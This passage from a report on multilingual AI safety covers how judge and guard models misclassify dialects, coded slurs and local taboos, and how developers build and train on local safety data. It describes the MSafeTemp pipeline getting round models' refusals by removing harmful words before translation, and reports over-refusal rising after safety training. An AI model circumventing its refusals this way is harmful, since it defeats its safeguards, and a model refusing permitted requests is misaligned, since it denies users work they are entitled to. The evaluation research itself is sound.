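A model may also pass the third test only because it accepts whatever is in the prompt. *The Culture Within* (2026) found that models abandoned correct answers about a country when the prompt included a norm that contradicted them. An auditor can check for this by including a false custom in some of the tasks. If the model accepts it as readily as a true one, any mistake in the supplied facts is likely to reach users.

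A model that passes the direct question but fails both tasks needs training in what to do with the information. *SEAM* gives clear examples. When shown the pages and asked whether to proceed, models using their reasoning modes said to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. They still carried out 18% to 51% of the harms when working as agents on the same tasks.

When a model fails all three tests, the auditor should ask it to restate the request in a separate conversation. If it can't, its language skills must improve before anyone can tell whether it would handle the harm safely, and its low attack success rate may not hold in the next version. If it can, it probably needs both the fact and training in how to respond. The auditor shouldn't simply drop the misunderstood prompts and compare languages on the rest, because the remaining prompts may be easier or of a different kind. For this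 reason, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) makes that comparison only as an extra check on its main results.

Suppose a model passes the larger tasks for 12 of 40 local harms. A developer who sees only the 30% score might commission 28 new facts. But if the model knows about 15 of the missed harms when asked, and uses those facts when the prompt supplies them, it needs practice in noticing those harms. If it knows about another harm but fails to act on it even with the fact in the prompt, it needs training in how to respond. Local people may have to supply facts for the remaining 12, which include any that the model failed because it misread the language.

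## Checking classifiers and judges on dialects, mixed languages and coded words

Most results in the last two sections depend on a model that marked answers as safe or unsafe. Similar models label training data and screen live conversations. If such a model misclassifies text in a dialect, a developer may train on wrong labels and never notice, because the same error distorts the test. Judges and guard models therefore need separate tests in the kinds of language people actually use.

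### How the errors spread

A judge's mistake enters the training data and can affect every conversation the finished model has, whereas a guard model's mistake usually affects only one. A guard trained on the judge's labels learns to let through a coded slur that the judge missed. If the judge labels ordinary dialect as abuse, the model learns to refuse people who speak that dialect.

Human labels can introduce the same errors. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review the evidence on African American English. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of this dialect with toxicity, and that models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. More recently,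 Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a popular open toxicity classifier scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic, on average, than standard American English.

A judge's errors also change the attack success rate. Let t be the true share of unsafe answers, h the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags:

measured rate = t × h + (1 − t) × f

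Suppose a model answers unsafely 10% of the time in both a standard language and a dialect. The judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in each, but it catches 90% of unsafe answers in the standard language and only 40% in the dialect. The measured rates of unsafe answers are then 9.9% and 4.9%, so the model looks about twice as safe in the dialect because the judge misses more unsafe answers there.

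Something like this may have happened in a test of Arabic dialects. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) sent 500 harmful prompts to seven models. GPT-5.2 judged 0.2% to 4.6% of the answers unsafe, depending on the model. When a person relabelled 242 of the answers, their labels matched GPT-5.2's on only 77.7%. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher. With that much disagreement, differences of a few percentage points between the models mean little.

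### Both errors in one dialect

People who speak the same dialect can have their harmless messages flagged and also receive harmful messages that the guard missed. In this invented example, a guard screens 1,000 messages in a standard language and 1,000 in a dialect, and 100 of each are harmful.

| | Standard language | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 45 of 900 | 225 of 900 |
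| Share of all flags that are wrong | 33% | 79% |

The guard misses taunts that use a food name as a slur, and it flags affectionate swearing between friends. If the dialect makes up 5% of traffic, overall accuracy is still about 93%, so these errors are hard to see in the average.

Lowering the guard's threshold, the score at which it flags a message, catches more of the taunts but also flags more of the friends' messages. To reduce both errors, the guard has to get better at telling the two apart.

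### Words and what people do with them

Sabadin and colleagues trace both errors to safety systems judging a message by its wording rather than by what the sender is doing. They tested five open systems in 11 languages, using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences were hateful but contained no slur or insult. Others were harmless but looked like hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

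The simplest system, a list of offensive words, flagged 52.7% of the harmless English sentences. In Arabic, where the list matched few words, it flagged 4.3% of the harmless sentences but missed all of the hateful ones. A longer list would mostly trade missed hateful sentences for wrongly flagged harmless ones.

Guard models did better, but unevenly:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
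|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it also missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Native speakers could tell the hateful Arabic sentences from the harmless ones fairly well, so the sentences were not simply ambiguous. Reporting only one type of error can mislead. Both guards flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, which would look like fair treatment without the figures for how much hate they missed in Hindi.

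A larger guard model didn't close the gap. The researchers measured how often each system scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one; random guessing would get 0.5. The small version of Qwen3Guard averaged 0.65 across nine languages, and the large version averaged 0.81. In Arabic, the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

This is good evidence that current guards rely too much on wording, although they were designed to judge requests to a chatbot and the test used them for something else. There is much less support for the remedy Sabadin and colleagues suggest, which is to train systems to recognise acts, such as asking a child to keep a secret or demanding money. They reason that these acts occur in every language, but they haven't tested this approach, and all three have ties to a company that develops such systems. Recognising acts also wouldn't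 settle every local case. Every jeonse contract involves a request for a large deposit, and whether it is a fraud depends only on the building's debts and the landlord's intentions.

### A benchmark for Singapore

In *RabakBench*, a test of guard models for Singapore, models did most of the writing and labelling while people checked their work at several points. Its developers, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, began with Singlish, an English-based creole that mixes in Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They built the benchmark in three stages:

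1. **Generate.** They collected comments from local web forums and reworded some as requests to a chatbot. One model also wrote new examples to fool five existing guards, while another suggested improvements. A person removed examples that made no sense or didn't fit local usage.
2. **Label.** Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples. For each person in turn, the researchers checked whether a model's labels were closer to those of the other five than that person's were. The three best models then labelled the full set by majority vote, using six categories of harm.
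3. **Translate.** Language professionals prepared 20 model translations each for Chinese, Malay and Tamil. GPT-4o mini used these examples to translate the rest, with instructions to keep the offensiveness as well as the meaning. The Singlish labels carried over unchanged.

This produced 1,341 examples in each of four languages, 5,364 in total. The three labelling models agreed with the human consensus fairly well, scoring 0.68 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But fifty examples are too few to include many rare slurs. If at least two of the three models missed a slur, the benchmark would record it as safe.

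The researchers tested 13 guards, five of them commercial services. Their measure was F1, which combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Average scores across the four languages ranged from 21.5 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails to 82.3 for Qwen3Guard. A few guards nearly stopped working outside English:

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
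|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

Even the high scores say little about over-flagging, because 76.6% of the examples are harmful. A guard that flags everything catches all the harm, and its flags are correct as often as harm occurs. If p is the harmful share, its score is:

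F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

With p = 0.766, that comes to about 87, higher than the average score of any guard in the test. An auditor therefore needs to know the share of harmless messages that were flagged, as well as the F1 score. Chua and colleagues describe such false alarms. For example, Singlish speakers use a phrase about jumping onto the train tracks to express frustration, but most guards treated it as a serious risk of self-harm.

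The comparison between guards is also somewhat unfair. The generated examples were designed to fool a group of guards that included four of the 13 tested. The researchers also gave gpt-oss-safeguard, which can follow written rules, the benchmark's own definitions, but they had to match most other guards' categories to those definitions.

### Local rules and African languages

A guard that accepts written rules could, in principle, follow different rules in each country. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten African languages, starting from English queries by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned each query into five to eight rules for a chatbot. Two other models wrote conversations in which the chatbot obeyed or broke the rules, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations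 into the African languages.

The researchers tested eight guards and seven general models. The F1 scores below compare six of them, with the language of the rules first.

| Model | English rules, English conversation | English rules, African conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
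| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

If half the conversations break a rule, as the design implies, a guard that flagged everything would score about 67. PolyGuard scores lower than that in all three settings. CultureGuard, which its developers built for nine languages but not these ten, barely reaches 67 when everything is in an African language. Some guards, such as NeMoGuard, also apply their own fixed categories, so their low scores may partly reflect a mismatch with the benchmark's rules.

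Most of the models that can follow supplied rules did better with English rules than with translated ones. Poor translation may be part of the reason. On an automatic check, the Igbo conversations had an average quality score of 92 out of 100, but the Igbo rules averaged only 43. The researchers discarded pairs in which either part scored below 70, which reduced the Igbo test from 388 pairs to 98. They had set that cut-off with help from just four native speakers, each of a different language, who checked 20 samples each. Until someone tests rules written by native speakers, a developer should probably keep the rules in English.

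People checked more of the data in *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which also covers ten African languages. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular countries, with two safe and two unsafe prompts for each. Three native speakers labelled every prompt. A guard can't pass by classifying prompts by topic alone, because the safe and unsafe prompts share a scenario.

Nearly half the guards had F1 scores of 53.1 or lower in the African languages. Among these, the Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the others mostly wrongly flagged harmless prompts. Leading closed models made far fewer errors of both kinds, so a general model may be a better judge than a specialised guard. But even the best models scored only about 59 at naming the category of harm, which matters when each category has its own policy.

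Training on the new data helped two small multilingual models tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. Tiny Aya Earth's score rose from 75.5 to 86.8 in the African languages. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B's score rose from 41.8 to 82.0 on the English versions, but the model got worse at naming the category.

Azime and colleagues also had trouble finding a judge for the models' answers, because some candidate judges' safeguards blocked the material. If a judge returns no label on the worst answers and the developer drops them, the measured rate of unsafe answers will be too low.

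### Local names and local taboos

A guard may do well on prompts that mention local things and still miss local harms. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) separates the two in seven South-East Asian languages and English. One part translates prompts from existing English safety tests. For another, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about local subjects such as festivals and landmarks. The third is based on lists of things not to do in each country, and its prompts ask for content that encourages people to do them.

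The guards scored higher on the prompts about festivals and landmarks than on the translated prompts, because the intent was usually clear. On the prompts about taboos, they scored about 36 points lower than on the translated prompts, on a 100-point scale. Switching from English to a South-East Asian language lowered scores by only 5 to 6 points, so the content was a much bigger problem than the language.

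But the 36-point drop overstates the difference in skill. On the measure the researchers used, a guard that guesses at random gets a score roughly equal to the share of harmful items in the test. Many of the taboo prompts were labelled "sensitive", a third label that the researchers counted as safe, so this part of the test had a smaller share of harmful prompts and guessing would score lower. When the guards classified answers, "sensitive" counted as harmful, and the drop was 21 points, still much larger than the effect of language.

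Tasawong and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 misclassified over 99% of the pairs in which a safe prompt received a harmful answer, often by marking both the prompt and the answer as safe. This failure matters for well-meaning users such as the Hausa speaker who received dangerous advice about local products and the visitor with the chrysanthemums, whose exchanges would both be pairs of this kind.

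Telling a model to consider the country's norms helped only when the model already had relevant knowledge. The instruction raised the taboo score by 7.3 points for a model trained on a lot of South-East Asian text, but lowered it by 1.5 for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Llama 3.3. Specialised training can make a larger difference. *SEA-Guard* reached an F1 of 57.9 on translated answers about taboos, compared with 2.6 for Google's Model Armor.

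### Dialects and coded words

Testing a guard in a standard language doesn't show how it handles that language's dialects. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) wrote 2,951 prompts in Standard Albanian for *AlbanianLLMSafety* and warn that these may underestimate the risk, because harmful slang often appears in dialect.

*ArabicDialectSafety* has 24,051 prompts by native speakers in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. The best classifier, which the researchers trained on part of this data, scored between 0.95 and 0.97 out of 1 on the standard language and four of the dialects, but 0.85 on Moroccan. On naming the type of harm, it scored 0.92 on Egyptian and 0.69 on Moroccan. Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that the Moroccan scores are lower because the dialect has more distinctive vocabulary and too little training data. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the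 dataset has less than half as many Algerian prompts as Moroccan ones and the classifier scored 0.95 on Algerian.

An answering model's safety can also change with the dialect. *SalamahBench* (2026) put the same requests into standard Arabic and five regional varieties, and the changes in attack success rate depended strongly on the model.

High scores on dialect prompts don't show that a classifier understands coded words. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, a simple method that counts words and letter sequences scored 0.93, almost as high as the best classifier, so most of the harmful prompts must contain recognisable harmful wording. A food name used as a slur contains no such wording, so this kind of test would hardly measure whether a classifier can detect it.

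Classifiers also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless sentences that contain reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. In a 2021 test that Sabadin and colleagues describe, four classifiers correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of these sentences, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Their training data probably contained plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used with affection.

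### When people disagree about the label

So far, the "correct" label has come from people who know the place, but people from different places often disagree. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and their age and gender. Only eight qualified. The researchers grouped the raters into cultural zones, which are sets of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey, and modelled each rating roughly like this:

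rating = severity of the item + habits of the rater + age, gender and ethnicity + cultural zone + chance

Adding the raters' cultural zone to the model improved its predictions in six of the eight datasets, even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The effect was small. On average, the zone explained less than 5% of the remaining differences between raters, so two people from the same zone may still disagree often.

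To estimate how many items this affects, Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. For each item and group, they estimated H, the probability that most people in the group would call the item unsafe. They then calculated the probability that group q would do so alone:

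S = H for group q × (1 − H) for each of the other groups

An item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for exactly one group. If a developer left that group out, the item would probably receive a "safe" label. In one case, all five raters from one group rated a remark about the Catholic Church as harmful and none of the eight from another did, which gives an S of about 0.98.

In four of the five datasets with enough data for a useful estimate, 11% to 14% of items met this condition, and in the fifth 3% did. The authors summarise this as roughly 10%. The figure is a share of all items that at least two groups had rated, although their conclusion calls it a share of unsafe items.

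The estimate depends heavily on the cut-off, and with a cut-off of 0.7 the overall share falls to about 3%. A group needs only three raters to be included, so one or two people can decide whether an item counts. For example, if two of three raters in one group call an item unsafe and none of three in another do, S is about 0.64. The method also treats each country as having one culture, so it can't detect disagreements between a majority and a minority in the same city. The estimate is still a good reason to record where raters come from, but 10% is a rough estimate for these datasets and shouldn't be applied to others.

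Models weren't reliable substitutes for the missing raters. On the dataset with all four groups, four language models did not consistently predict the groups' judgements better than a rule that called everything unsafe. Trained models were somewhat better at finding items the groups would disagree on, so a developer could use one to choose which items to send to a wider set of people.

### The case for one standard

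Even if labels vary by region, there are good arguments against letting each region decide what is harmful. Error rates in Hausa and French are comparable only if the labels follow the same rules. A local majority may also approve of harm to a minority. One comment in the ratings data wished Uganda well in fighting homosexuality and linked homosexuality to violence and grooming. Eleven of 15 raters from one group of countries marked it harmful, but only one of five from another did. A developer who followed the second group would label the comment safe, even though it endangers gay people.

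Local law can be a poor guide for the same reason. *RabakBench* bases its list of protected traits on Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, which leave out sexuality. Its labelling instructions therefore class derogatory language about sexuality as an insult, never as hate.

The opposing view is that a single standard usually reflects the standard of whoever wrote it. Abdullahi and colleagues want regions to have some say over what behaviour is acceptable, and Chua and colleagues conclude that a single policy isn't enough for a global product. This view is most convincing when the harm depends on the place, as with a gift that suggests death or a photograph that breaks a local law. It is much weaker for threats, fraud and contempt for a group, which are harmful everywhere.

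Most of the errors in this section would be errors under any standard of harm. For example, a guard model that classifies a Singlish complaint as a suicide threat gets the speaker's meaning wrong. *AFRIGUARD* offers a reasonable compromise, with ten shared categories of harm and separate scenarios for each country. Where local people disagree, as Thai annotators did about criticism of the royal family, a "sensitive" label preserves more information than a narrow majority vote.

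### Testing a judge before using it

An auditor can test a judge or guard before it labels any training data:

1. **Collect matched cases.** People who speak the dialect write harmful messages and harmless ones that look similar, including some that mix languages or use another script. For each coded word, they write a taunt, an ordinary use and a question from someone who wants to know what it means.
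2. **Label them separately.** At least three local people label each case without seeing the model's answer. The auditor records where they come from and keeps their disagreements.
3. **Run the model as the developer will use it.** This means the same instructions, threshold and context. The auditor counts blocked or missing labels as a separate result.
4. **Report both errors for each dialect.** The report gives the share of harm missed and the share of harmless messages flagged, with the number of cases behind each.

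Small tests can produce large gaps by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten dialects, the gap between the best and worst dialects would average 9.2 points in a test with 100 cases per dialect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a dialect with an error rate 10 points higher than the others, an auditor needs about 200 cases per dialect for each type of error. With a 5-point difference, the auditor needs about 800.

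Few communities can supply 800 examples of one kind of harm. A smaller test can still reveal a serious failure, such as a guard that misses every use of a slur. The auditor can then send messages in the affected dialect to reviewers who speak it until the guard improves.

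## Building the missing data and training on it

When an auditor finds that a dataset lacks examples of jeonse fraud or that a guard misses a slur, someone has to write the missing examples. Developers can do this in at least six ways. All six can produce text in the right language, so they differ mainly in where the knowledge of the harm comes from.

| Method | What a model supplies | What comes from outside | Local harms it will probably miss |
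|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wording in the new language | English prompts and labels | Nearly all |
| Model-written adaptation | Local names and customs | English prompts and labels | Those with no English counterpart |
| Agents guided by topic, country and persona | Prompts, answers and labels | A list of topics | Those the models have not learned |
| Templates filled from lists | Wording, and often the lists too | English prompts, sometimes lists | Those not on the list |
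| Web search with native review | Candidate harms and prompts | Web pages, native speakers' choices | Those nobody has described online |
| Writing by hand | Nothing, or some rewording later | Everything else | Those the writers forget or have never met |

### Translating and adapting English prompts

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, measured how much a model's local rewriting adds to plain translation. They started with an English dataset for training guard models and ended with 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues credits native speakers with checking the examples, but Joshi and colleagues describe a pipeline that needs no human input, and mention only a manual check of a small subset. The pipeline has five steps:

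1. A model separates samples about a particular culture from generic ones.
2. A second model rewrites the cultural samples for a target country, still in English. For India, it turned a request for jokes about Jews into one for jokes about Sikhs.
3. Four models vote on whether each rewritten sample is safe. The researchers keep it only if the vote matches the original label.
4. Google Translate puts the samples into the target language.
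5. The researchers translate each sample back into English and discard it if a guard model's label has changed. They also drop poor translations.

An English-only guard built on the same model averaged 63.26 out of 100 across the multilingual tests. Training on translated data raised the average to 79.96, and adding the local rewriting raised it to 81.04, so most of the gain came from translation. On one test of culturally specific toxic language, translated and annotated by people, the rewriting lowered the score from 90.39 to 89.87.

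The pipeline removes much of the local content, so a gain of about one point doesn't prove that such content matters little. The first step treats ordinary crimes as generic, and the researchers give robbing a house as an example. A rental scam would probably count as generic too, so it could reach a Korean dataset without any mention of jeonse. The third step discards every sample whose label changes with the country. If a harmless question about flowers became one about taking chrysanthemums to a French host, and the four models noticed the problem, the researchers would discard it. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the rewriting model sometimes left the text unchanged or changed it only superficially.

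### Guiding a generator by country and topic

*SEA-Guard* starts from 53 cultural categories, including food, festivals and politics, instead of English prompts. Its data covers English and seven other languages used in South-East Asia.

1. The system chooses a topic, a country, a type of prompt and the label that the prompt should have. It favours combinations with few samples so far.
2. A model writes guidelines for that combination, much like the instructions that human annotators receive.
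3. Another model reads the guidelines and a persona, which specifies a country, an age and a sex. It then writes the prompt in English and a local language.
4. Four models write answers.
5. A model labels the prompts and answers, reasoning through each case ten separate times.
6. Automatic checks discard prompts with the wrong label or country. A simple word-counting program then identifies samples that a guard could classify from their wording alone, and the researchers remove those as well.

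The last check reduced the data from a million samples per language to 870,000. Naming the country matters because neighbours can share a festival but celebrate it differently. The researchers give the example of Songkran, which has a ritual bathing at the start in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand, so correct advice about its timing in one country is wrong in the other.

In each reasoning pass, the labelling model picks one of five grades, from safe (0) to harmful (1) in steps of 0.25. The score h is the average:

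h = sum of (severity of each grade × share of passes that chose it)

A score h below 0.33 means safe, a score above 0.66 means harmful, and anything between is "sensitive". If four passes return safe, three return the middle grade and three return harmful, h is 0.45 and the label is "sensitive".

Ten passes are a sensible way to find borderline cases, but they only measure how much the model's answers vary. If the model has never learned that a food name is also a slur, all ten passes may return "safe", as they would for a recipe. The label check can then make the gap worse. When a generator uses the slur in a prompt meant to be harmful and the labelling model interprets it as food, the two labels disagree and the system discards the prompt.

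For the human check, 32 native speakers reviewed 100 samples each. They rated 79.51% high quality and 12.25% borderline, with correct labels but weaker writing. The remaining 8.24% were low quality, with faults in both the writing and the label. Most of these were in Burmese, where text that mixed languages was often mislabeled, so the overall figures overstate the quality of the Burmese data. As with the checked stereotype lists, the ratings don't show which harms are missing.

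The researchers trained three guards on this data and compared them with other guards on the South-East Asia benchmark from the previous section. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a guard scores higher the more often it ranks harmful items above harmless ones. The table covers the region's languages, excluding English.

| Guard | Prompts about festivals, landmarks and similar subjects | Prompts about taboos | Answers about taboos |
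|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 12B | 99.0 | 61.7 | 73.2 |
| SEA-Guard 4B | 98.8 | 61.2 | 69.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 96.0 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.0 | 47.6 | 71.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 95.6 | 44.1 | 65.2 |
| Google Model Armor | 75.6 | 33.8 | 59.1 |

With English included, the largest SEA-Guard averaged 80.0 on prompts and 74.3 on answers, compared with 78.0 and 60.5 for ShieldGemma 27B and 74.6 and 72.8 for Qwen3Guard 8B. The SEA-Guard figures are averages of the scores in the paper's table, though the paper's text gives 79.5 and 75.2.

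This is good evidence that generated local data can improve a guard, even though the same five researchers built the benchmark. On taboo prompts, their guard scores much higher than Qwen3Guard but only 2.3 points higher than ShieldGemma, and at 61.7 it still makes many mistakes. More data of the same kind may not fix them, since the average score did not rise steadily when the researchers went from 200,000 to 600,000 samples per language. They still preferred the larger set because smaller ones covered rare and culturally specific cases poorly.

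### Filling templates from a list

Models trained to be safe often refuse to translate or adapt a harmful request, which makes them awkward tools for producing safety data. For MSafeTemp, Neuwinger and colleagues got round this by taking the harmful words out first:

1. A model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks, such as "target group".
2. The model translates the rest and writes two paraphrases.
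3. It fills the blanks with generic harmful details to make one set of prompts, and with harmless details to make another. For a third set, it uses entries from a list of local groups, organisations, events and ideas.
4. A judge from a different model family checks the results.

The roughly 1.8 million prompts, in 44 languages, all descend from 2,500 English requests, so their number is a poor measure of the variety of harms they cover. The local lists were also of limited use, because only 28% of templates had a blank that a local entry could sensibly fill.

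Some of the harmless versions are requests that deserve a full answer. Others have a legitimate purpose, but a full answer would give away something harmful, so the training answer helps only in part. The second kind could be useful for local harms, for example when someone asks about a coded slur and needs its meaning but not a page of insults.

Safety specialists fluent in the languages made 600 judgements on a sample of the prompts. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They called 19% of the harmless labels wrong and were unsure about another 12%, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful. A model trained on such examples may answer some requests it should handle more carefully.

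### When a model wrote the list

Templates could contain any amount of local knowledge if local people wrote the lists. For MSafeTemp, Google's Gemma 4 wrote the lists and a Gemini model checked them. The researchers reviewed lists by hand only for the few languages they used to develop the method. The lists therefore have the same gaps as Gemma's knowledge.

The lists are short, and some of the shortest are for languages with less training text. Thai has 68 entries, Yoruba has 27 and Swahili has 19. The five most common Swahili entries account for 77.1% of the local details in the Swahili training prompts. The generator had little freedom to go beyond the lists, and 98.2% of its local details came straight from them.

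The human ratings are little help in judging this risk. Reviewers gave cultural fit an average of 4.46 out of 5, but they covered ten European languages and Chinese, not Swahili or Yoruba.

A short list can also encourage stereotyping. Each entry records the roles that a group or organisation may play in a harmful request, so the training data repeatedly shows the same few groups in the same harmful contexts. In one Swiss German example, the generic prompt concerned discrimination against older job applicants, and the local version replaced them with asylum seekers. Asylum seekers do face discrimination, but MSafeTemp's training mix has a category for localised harmful prompts and none for localised harmless ones. A model could learn to refuse whenever someone mentions asylum seekers, including when an asylum seeker asks for help with a job application. The over-refusal tests would probably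 not catch this, since their harmless prompts don't draw on the local lists either.

The other methods have similar weaknesses. Replacing Jews with Sikhs in a joke assumes that prejudice against the two groups takes the same form. *SEA-Guard* describes a prompt that treats all Indonesians as Muslims, which an existing guard failed to block. A generator given only a persona's country, age and sex could easily make the same assumption.

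### How far safe behaviour carries over

The best defence of generated data is that it doesn't need to include every harm. If training on some harms and languages also makes a model safer on others, an effect researchers call transfer, then a dataset with large gaps may still provide most of the safety benefit of a complete one.

In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues trained Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on a mixture in which 15% of the examples concerned safety. Fine-tuning followed by preference training cut harmful answers by 54.7% across six languages. The trained model's answers to ordinary requests also beat the original model's in 71% of comparisons. Training on global harms alone reduced unsafe answers to local prompts too, although by less than for global ones. Adding local examples also reduced unsafe answers to global prompts.

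GPT-4 chose the preferred training answers and also scored the final ones, though the researchers checked its scoring against human judgements. The result still suggests that global safety data helps somewhat against local harm. It probably helps more when the harm is recognisable without local knowledge. One of the study's Russian prompts combines an ethnic slur with talk of suicide, so a model could refuse it because it mentions suicide, without recognising the slur.

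Neuwinger and colleagues tested newer models with far more data. They first fine-tuned each model on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general instructions, which made up about three-quarters of the training. They then used preference training on pairs of each model's own answers. The table shows attack success and over-refusal on the multilingual HarmBench prompts, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the figure before training, after fine-tuning and after preference training.

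| Model | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B-Instruct | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |

Apertus became safer and more willing to answer harmless requests, but it lost almost 12 points in mathematics. The researchers think the quality of the general instructions may explain the loss, in which case better instructions might avoid it. Olmo, in contrast, refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before. The over-refusal figures also depend on the test. On a separate English set of harmless requests, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although the researchers judged that around a fifth of that set deserved a refusal.

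The improvement spread to languages not in the training data. On translated prompts, Apertus's attack success rate fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in the 43 non-English training languages, and from 11.0% to 2.3% in 16 others. Llama's fell from 16.0% to about 2% in both groups. This is encouraging for developers who can't afford data in every language.

The training worked much less well in some languages than it did on average. Apertus's rate fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, neither of which was in the training data. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was a training language. Perhaps the original model understood so little Amharic that it could rarely give a harmful answer, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. A developer should therefore check each language separately before relying on transfer.

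### Harms on nobody's list

Safety training transfers more easily to a new language than to a harm the model has no information about. A request for help with fraud is still recognisable in Galician, but a coded slur may look like a food name in every language the model has learned. Training the model to refuse fraud won't teach it what the slur means.

MSafeTemp's localised tests don't show whether training helps with local harms that AI-generated data misses. After training, the attack success rate against Apertus on localised prompts fell to 0.1%, both in the training languages and in the others. But Gemma wrote the lists of local details used in both the training and test prompts. Although the researchers used different original English requests for training and testing, they didn't separate the local entries, so a group on the German list could appear in both. The languages outside the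 training data are a better test because they had their own lists, but those lists still contain only what Gemma could produce.

The prompts that native speakers wrote for the Aya study provide a more independent check. About half of them test local harms, if their mix of local and global harms resembles that of the training seeds. Across all the prompts, Apertus's score for harmful answers fell from 0.7 to 0.1, where lower is safer. This is a good sign, but the original score left little room for improvement, and the score combines local and global harms.

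MSafeTemp also has no category for good-faith requests that call for a warning, such as the one about chrysanthemums, so its results don't show whether a trained model would warn the visitor.

Researchers can directly test whether training transfers to unlisted harms by collecting local harms from people, training on some, and keeping the rest out of every stage of the pipeline. The plan below includes this test.

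### A plan for one country

Suppose a developer has $60,000 to improve how a model handles local harms in South Korea. The developer spends $6,000 on computing and the other $54,000 on paying local people for 1,800 hours of work at $30 an hour. The figures are invented, but the proportions are a reasonable starting point.

| Work by local people | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two separate teams list local harms and merge their lists | 300 |
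| Writing and checking a note on each of 200 training harms | 300 |
| Writing 800 training prompts with answers | 200 |
| Checking 2,000 generated examples | 100 |
| Writing 800 test prompts | 140 |
| Judging the model's answers before and after training | 160 |
| Briefings, breaks and support | 150 |
| Reserve for later rounds | 450 |
| Total | 1,800 |

Teams of people should list the harms without seeing each other's lists or any model's suggestions. The teams should include tenants, pensioners, migrants and dialect speakers. Some interviews should be done by phone or in person, because a written survey would miss some people. If the lists overlap as much as in the earlier example of two teams, the teams will have identified 300 different harms between them and probably missed at least 300 more.

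Before anyone writes a prompt, the developer sets aside about 100 of the 300 harms for testing. It chooses them at random but keeps related harms in the same set. If the training data included one form of jeonse fraud and the test included a slight variation, the model could pass without having learned anything general.

For each of the other 200, a local person writes a short note. It gives the relevant fact, who could get hurt, what a good answer would do, and harmless uses of the same words. People from any group that the note mentions should review it, since a majority's account of a minority can easily be a stereotype. Local writers then produce four prompts with answers:

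- a malicious request, where one makes sense;
- a good-faith question that calls for a warning;
- a longer task with the problem as a side detail;
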